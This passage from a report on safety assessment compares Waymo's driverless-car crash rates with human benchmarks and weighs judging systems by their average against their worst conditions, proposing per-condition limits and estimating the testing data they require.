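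Investigators would also replay each failure in simulation and change the attributes back to ordinary values, one or more at a time, to find out how many unusual values had to coincide to cause the failure. If the number was almost always one or two, pairwise tests with enough repetitions would be a reasonable way to look for the worst condition.

Some failures might happen at attribute values where many other trips and repeated simulations went well. Chance could explain a few of these, but if they shared a feature missing from the list, such as a particular kind of coat, the description would be incomplete. If investigators able to recognise such features found none in 60 independent failures, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that unlisted conditions cause fewer than 5% of failures. If unlisted conditions caused half the failures, the ODD would still define where the car may drive,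 but a worst-condition margin calculated from it could be far too large.

A bank could run the same study on an agent with a narrow task and complete logs. For a general assistant, almost every failure would fit one of Khlaaf's broad categories, so investigators would need to check whether the categories predict which requests fail.

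## Whether to judge a system by its average or its worst condition

An assessor who knows a system's failure rate in every condition must still decide what to do if the system is very good on average but poor in one condition. Driverless taxis are a useful test of this choice because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and American law requires their operators to report crashes.

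### Waymo's average

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

The Waymo crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It excludes freeways from both datasets, and it cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

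Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles amounts to about 182 crashes, compared with about 1,023 at the human rate of 3.77. If the human rate were exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would be roughly 79% to 85%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. The estimate for serious injuries is less precise, with an interval of roughly 85% to 99%, because it is based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

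| Area | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Which city is worst depends on the measure. Los Angeles has the highest crash rate and the smallest percentage reduction, but Phoenix has the smallest absolute reduction, at 1.39 crashes per million miles.

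The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of their remaining injury crashes. Waymo does not break its results down by weather or light.

### Independent assessments

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found a large reduction in crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers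 did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Much of the gap is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Both studies find that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but how much less depends heavily on which human driving they are compared with.

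Empty cars complicate the comparison further, because a crash involving one puts fewer people at risk of injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. Among driverless cars with someone on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags inflated also fell by 82%.

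### Failures in particular conditions

Several failures of driverless cars happened in conditions that an assessor could have named in advance.

| Condition | What the car did | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway work zones (Waymo, 2026) | Drove into active work zones | No collisions or injuries, according to Waymo | California barred the cars from freeways |
| Stopped school buses (Waymo, 2025) | Drove past them | No reported injuries | Software recall in December 2025 |
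| Power cut in San Francisco (Waymo, 2025) | Stopped at junctions with dead traffic lights | Blocked traffic | Waymo suspended its service for a time |
| School zone (Waymo) | Struck a 9-year-old child | Minor injuries | Federal investigation |
| Pedestrian thrown into the car's path by another vehicle (Cruise, 2023) | Dragged the pedestrian | Probably made the injuries worse | The company's driverless programme closed |

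California changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its cars from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated entries into work zones and a video of a car trying to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt. It then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was the second freeway pause of the year. The California ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

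Few of these failures affect Waymo's 82% figure. The comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes involving contact with the Waymo car. A car that passes a stopped school bus on a city street without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash, so it slightly improves the average. The collision with the child should count, but only as one injury crash among about 182.

The average shows that, on city streets, any weaknesses the cars have did not cause enough injuries to outweigh the cars' advantages, but it cannot show how they behave in a work zone or how close they came to hitting someone.

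### How much an average can hide

Suppose, using partly invented figures, that a fleet has Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary driving, but a rate of 37.7 in one condition. If, for simplicity, the human rate is 3.77 in all conditions, the fleet's rate in that one condition is ten times the human rate.

| Share of miles in the bad condition | Fleet's overall rate | Compared with human drivers |
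|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 82% fewer crashes |
| 0.1% | 0.71 | 81% fewer |
| 1% | 1.04 | 72% fewer |
| 5% | 2.52 | 33% fewer |
| 10% | 4.37 | 16% more |

If the bad condition makes up one mile in a thousand, it lowers the reduction by only one percentage point. That is well within the statistical uncertainty, so nobody could detect it from the overall rate.

To find such a condition, an assessor needs the miles driven in it as well as the crashes. Teoh and colleagues report that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This might mean that the cars perform badly in the dark, or that taxis drive more at night. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Without mileage by light and weather, the researchers could not calculate crash rates for darkness or wet roads.

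A study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which Jang summarises, provides some evidence that automated vehicles perform worse in certain conditions. It compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with about 35,000 involving human-driven ones in matched circumstances. The automated vehicles were less likely to have an accident in most circumstances, but more than five times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning. The study mixed driverless cars with cars that assist a human driver, so the figures do not apply to Waymo in particular, but they show that a good overall result can coexist with a serious weakness at certain times of day.

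### The case for the average

Judging a system by its average condition takes into account the injuries it prevents. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until they could handle every work zone, and people had driven those miles instead, most of those 841 crashes would have happened. Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying automated cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for a much better system.

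Human drivers also do worse in some conditions, and their crash rates are generally higher late at night than during the day. A regulator who required a driverless car to be excellent in every condition would hold it to a standard that no human driver meets. Teoh and colleagues consider the average human driver an important baseline, but they caution that beating it does not make a car "safe", because the human figures include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive.

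Another argument is that the condition with the worst measured result is often just the one with the least data. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes, which over that distance are consistent with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there. The measures differ, but the later figure does not suggest a special problem in that city. Similarly, the early rate of collisions with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes, while the larger data set shows 86% fewer cyclist collisions with injuries.

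The problem grows with the number of conditions. If a system fails in 1% of cases in each of 50 conditions, and testers run 100 tests in each, at least one condition will probably show four or more failures. A developer who worked on that condition would be responding to random variation. The worst result also depends on how finely testers divide the envelope, because they can always split a category such as "wet nights" until one of the smaller categories contains almost only failures.

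### The case for the worst condition

An average does not show who bears the remaining risk. A road worker may gain a little from safer intersections, but that hardly makes up for cars driving into the work zone. Children who cross in front of a stopped school bus are in a similar position because they depend on every driver stopping.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that when no human is driving, the definition of safety should expand beyond the risk from identified hazards to include legal and ethical constraints and the requirement that the car enforce its own operating limits. Under such a definition, driving past a stopped school bus is a safety failure even if no child is there.

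Exposure can also change quickly. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco grew almost 200-fold, from 0.07 million miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. Freeways were a new type of road for the service, and they account for about 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied. In the invented example above, the fleet becomes more dangerous than human drivers once the bad condition exceeds about 8% of its miles, and an average from last year's roads would not reveal that risk.

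Finally, the cars in a fleet share software. A human driver who misreads a road closure does not make other drivers more likely to do the same, but a software fault in one driverless car is present in every car that runs the same version, and a power cut can expose it in hundreds of cars at once. Shared software also makes faults easier to correct than human drivers' mistakes, because one update can fix the whole fleet. This helps only if the update works, however, and the second freeway pause of 2026 suggests that some conditions are hard to solve.

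Judging a system by its average condition and judging it by its worst both have merit, but the two approaches conflict less than they seem to when a developer can remove the bad condition from the operational design domain. California stopped Waymo's freeway service but left its city service running, so most of the average benefit remained. Traffic light failures and school buses are harder to remove, because a taxi cannot know when the lights will fail and can avoid school buses only by staying off many ordinary streets at certain hours.

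### An average target with a limit for each condition

A combined rule requires a system to pass both tests. If p_k is the share of use in condition k and θ_k is the failure probability there, the system passes if

Σ p_kθ_k ≤ T, and θ_k ≤ c_k for every condition k,

where T is the target for the average and c_k is the limit for each condition.

With the variation assumed earlier, the braking car fails on 4.9% of all demands, so it would meet an average target of 5% even though it fails on 93% of wet-night demands. It would fail a limit of 20% for each condition. If the car slowed to 15 m/s on wet nights, its failure probability in that condition would fall to about 17% and its average to about 3.4%, so it would meet both limits. These limits are far too lenient for a real car, but the same arithmetic applies to strict ones.

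*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and regards a system as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level. Adding up the risk across all conditions gives an average, but the report also defines tolerable risk as what society accepts "under specified contexts or operational conditions", which allows a separate limit for each condition. Aviation already uses both approaches. Its safety record is an average over flights, while the strength rules for airliners apply throughout the flight envelope.

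Robot developers could require a robot to meet the limits before release. They would divide the tests into cells, each with one combination of conditions, and mark the cells in which a failure could seriously hurt someone. If the result in the worst of these safety-critical cells missed its limit, the robot could not go into service, however well it did elsewhere. A weak result in a harmless cell, such as folding towels badly in dim light, would not block release.

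The tests have to cover the complete system because, as *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes, an error in one stage can spread to later ones. In the Cruise accident, the car's perception system misclassified the situation, and the planner then pulled the car over instead of keeping it where it was. Pulling over is normally safe, so a separate test of the planner could easily have missed the danger.

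### The data a combined rule needs

A gate that allows no failures would reject almost every good system. Suppose there are 50 safety-critical cells, each with a failure rate limit of 1%, and testers run 300 tests per cell, enough to show with 95% confidence that a cell meets its limit if no test fails. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every cell, a tenth of the limit, would fail about 15 of the 15,000 tests on average. Its chance of passing them all is less than one in a million.

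A fairer gate would use about 1,050 tests per cell and allow up to five failures in each. It would still stop a robot with a 1% failure rate in any one cell about 95% of the time, and it would pass the robot with a 0.1% rate about 96% of the time. This requires 52,500 tests in total, which is practical in simulation but rarely on a physical robot.

Road data are even slower to collect. The next table gives the distance a fleet must drive in one condition without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its crash rate there is below the average human rate. The human rates for injuries are Waymo's benchmarks, and the rate for fatal crashes is calculated from the counts in Teoh and colleagues' study.

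| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed in the condition | Total miles if the condition is 1% of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 80 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 1.4 billion |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 136 million | 14 billion |

If somebody published the miles driven in a condition that makes up 1% of Waymo's driving, its 271 million total miles could therefore support a limit on injury crashes in that condition, but not on serious injuries. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles, even across all its driving, for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

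Regulators can get evidence sooner by counting dangerous acts instead of crashes. Useful measures include the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally and the share of work-zone closures that they enter. Both require a count of all encounters, and only the operator's logs are likely to include the uneventful ones. Simulation can help with the rarest cases. Waymo reports that in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, such tests cover known kinds of crash and would not reveal a kind that only driverless cars have.

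Public data fall well short of these needs. Operators do not have to publish their mileage, and Waymo was the only company in the IIHS study that published enough to calculate a crash rate. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports by month, location and whether a human supervises the car. A combined rule would also need mileage by road type, light and weather.

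The crash reports also have gaps. Teoh and colleagues consider reading them all by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a language model to sort them, and its output matched the coded crash type in 74% of the cases that could be checked. The model classified 18% of crashes in which an airbag inflated as ones where nobody would have called the police, because the operator's description never mentioned the airbag. If descriptions omit something so obvious, they may also omit a wet road or a low sun.

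### Testing the two approaches on new roads

Part of the dispute is about prediction, which can be tested each time a driverless service expands. Before a company enters a new city or type of road, assessors could record two forecasts of failures there, one based only on the fleet's existing average and one that combines results for individual conditions with the expected mix of conditions in the new place. After a year, they could compare both forecasts with the injuries and dangerous acts that the cars caused.

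The evidence so far is mixed. Waymo's average carried over well between cities, with injury crashes at least 65% below the human benchmark in all five, but it did not predict how the cars would perform in freeway work zones. Separate limits would add cost without much safety if the average kept predicting results well in new conditions, but if fleets with excellent averages kept handling some new conditions badly, regulators would have good reason to require limits before each expansion. Five cities and one new type of road are too few to show whether separate limits are needed, and other companies would have to publish their mileage before anyone could repeat the test on their fleets.

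Even with perfect forecasts, people would still disagree about values. Suppose keeping driverless cars off freeways for a year would prevent injuries to two road workers but lead to 20 injuries among people who travelled in human-driven cars instead. Someone who considers only the total number of injuries would lift the ban, while someone who thinks no group should face a higher risk for the benefit of others might keep it. The National Academies' report says that defining tolerable risk requires a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. In this example, that dialogue would have to include the road workers.
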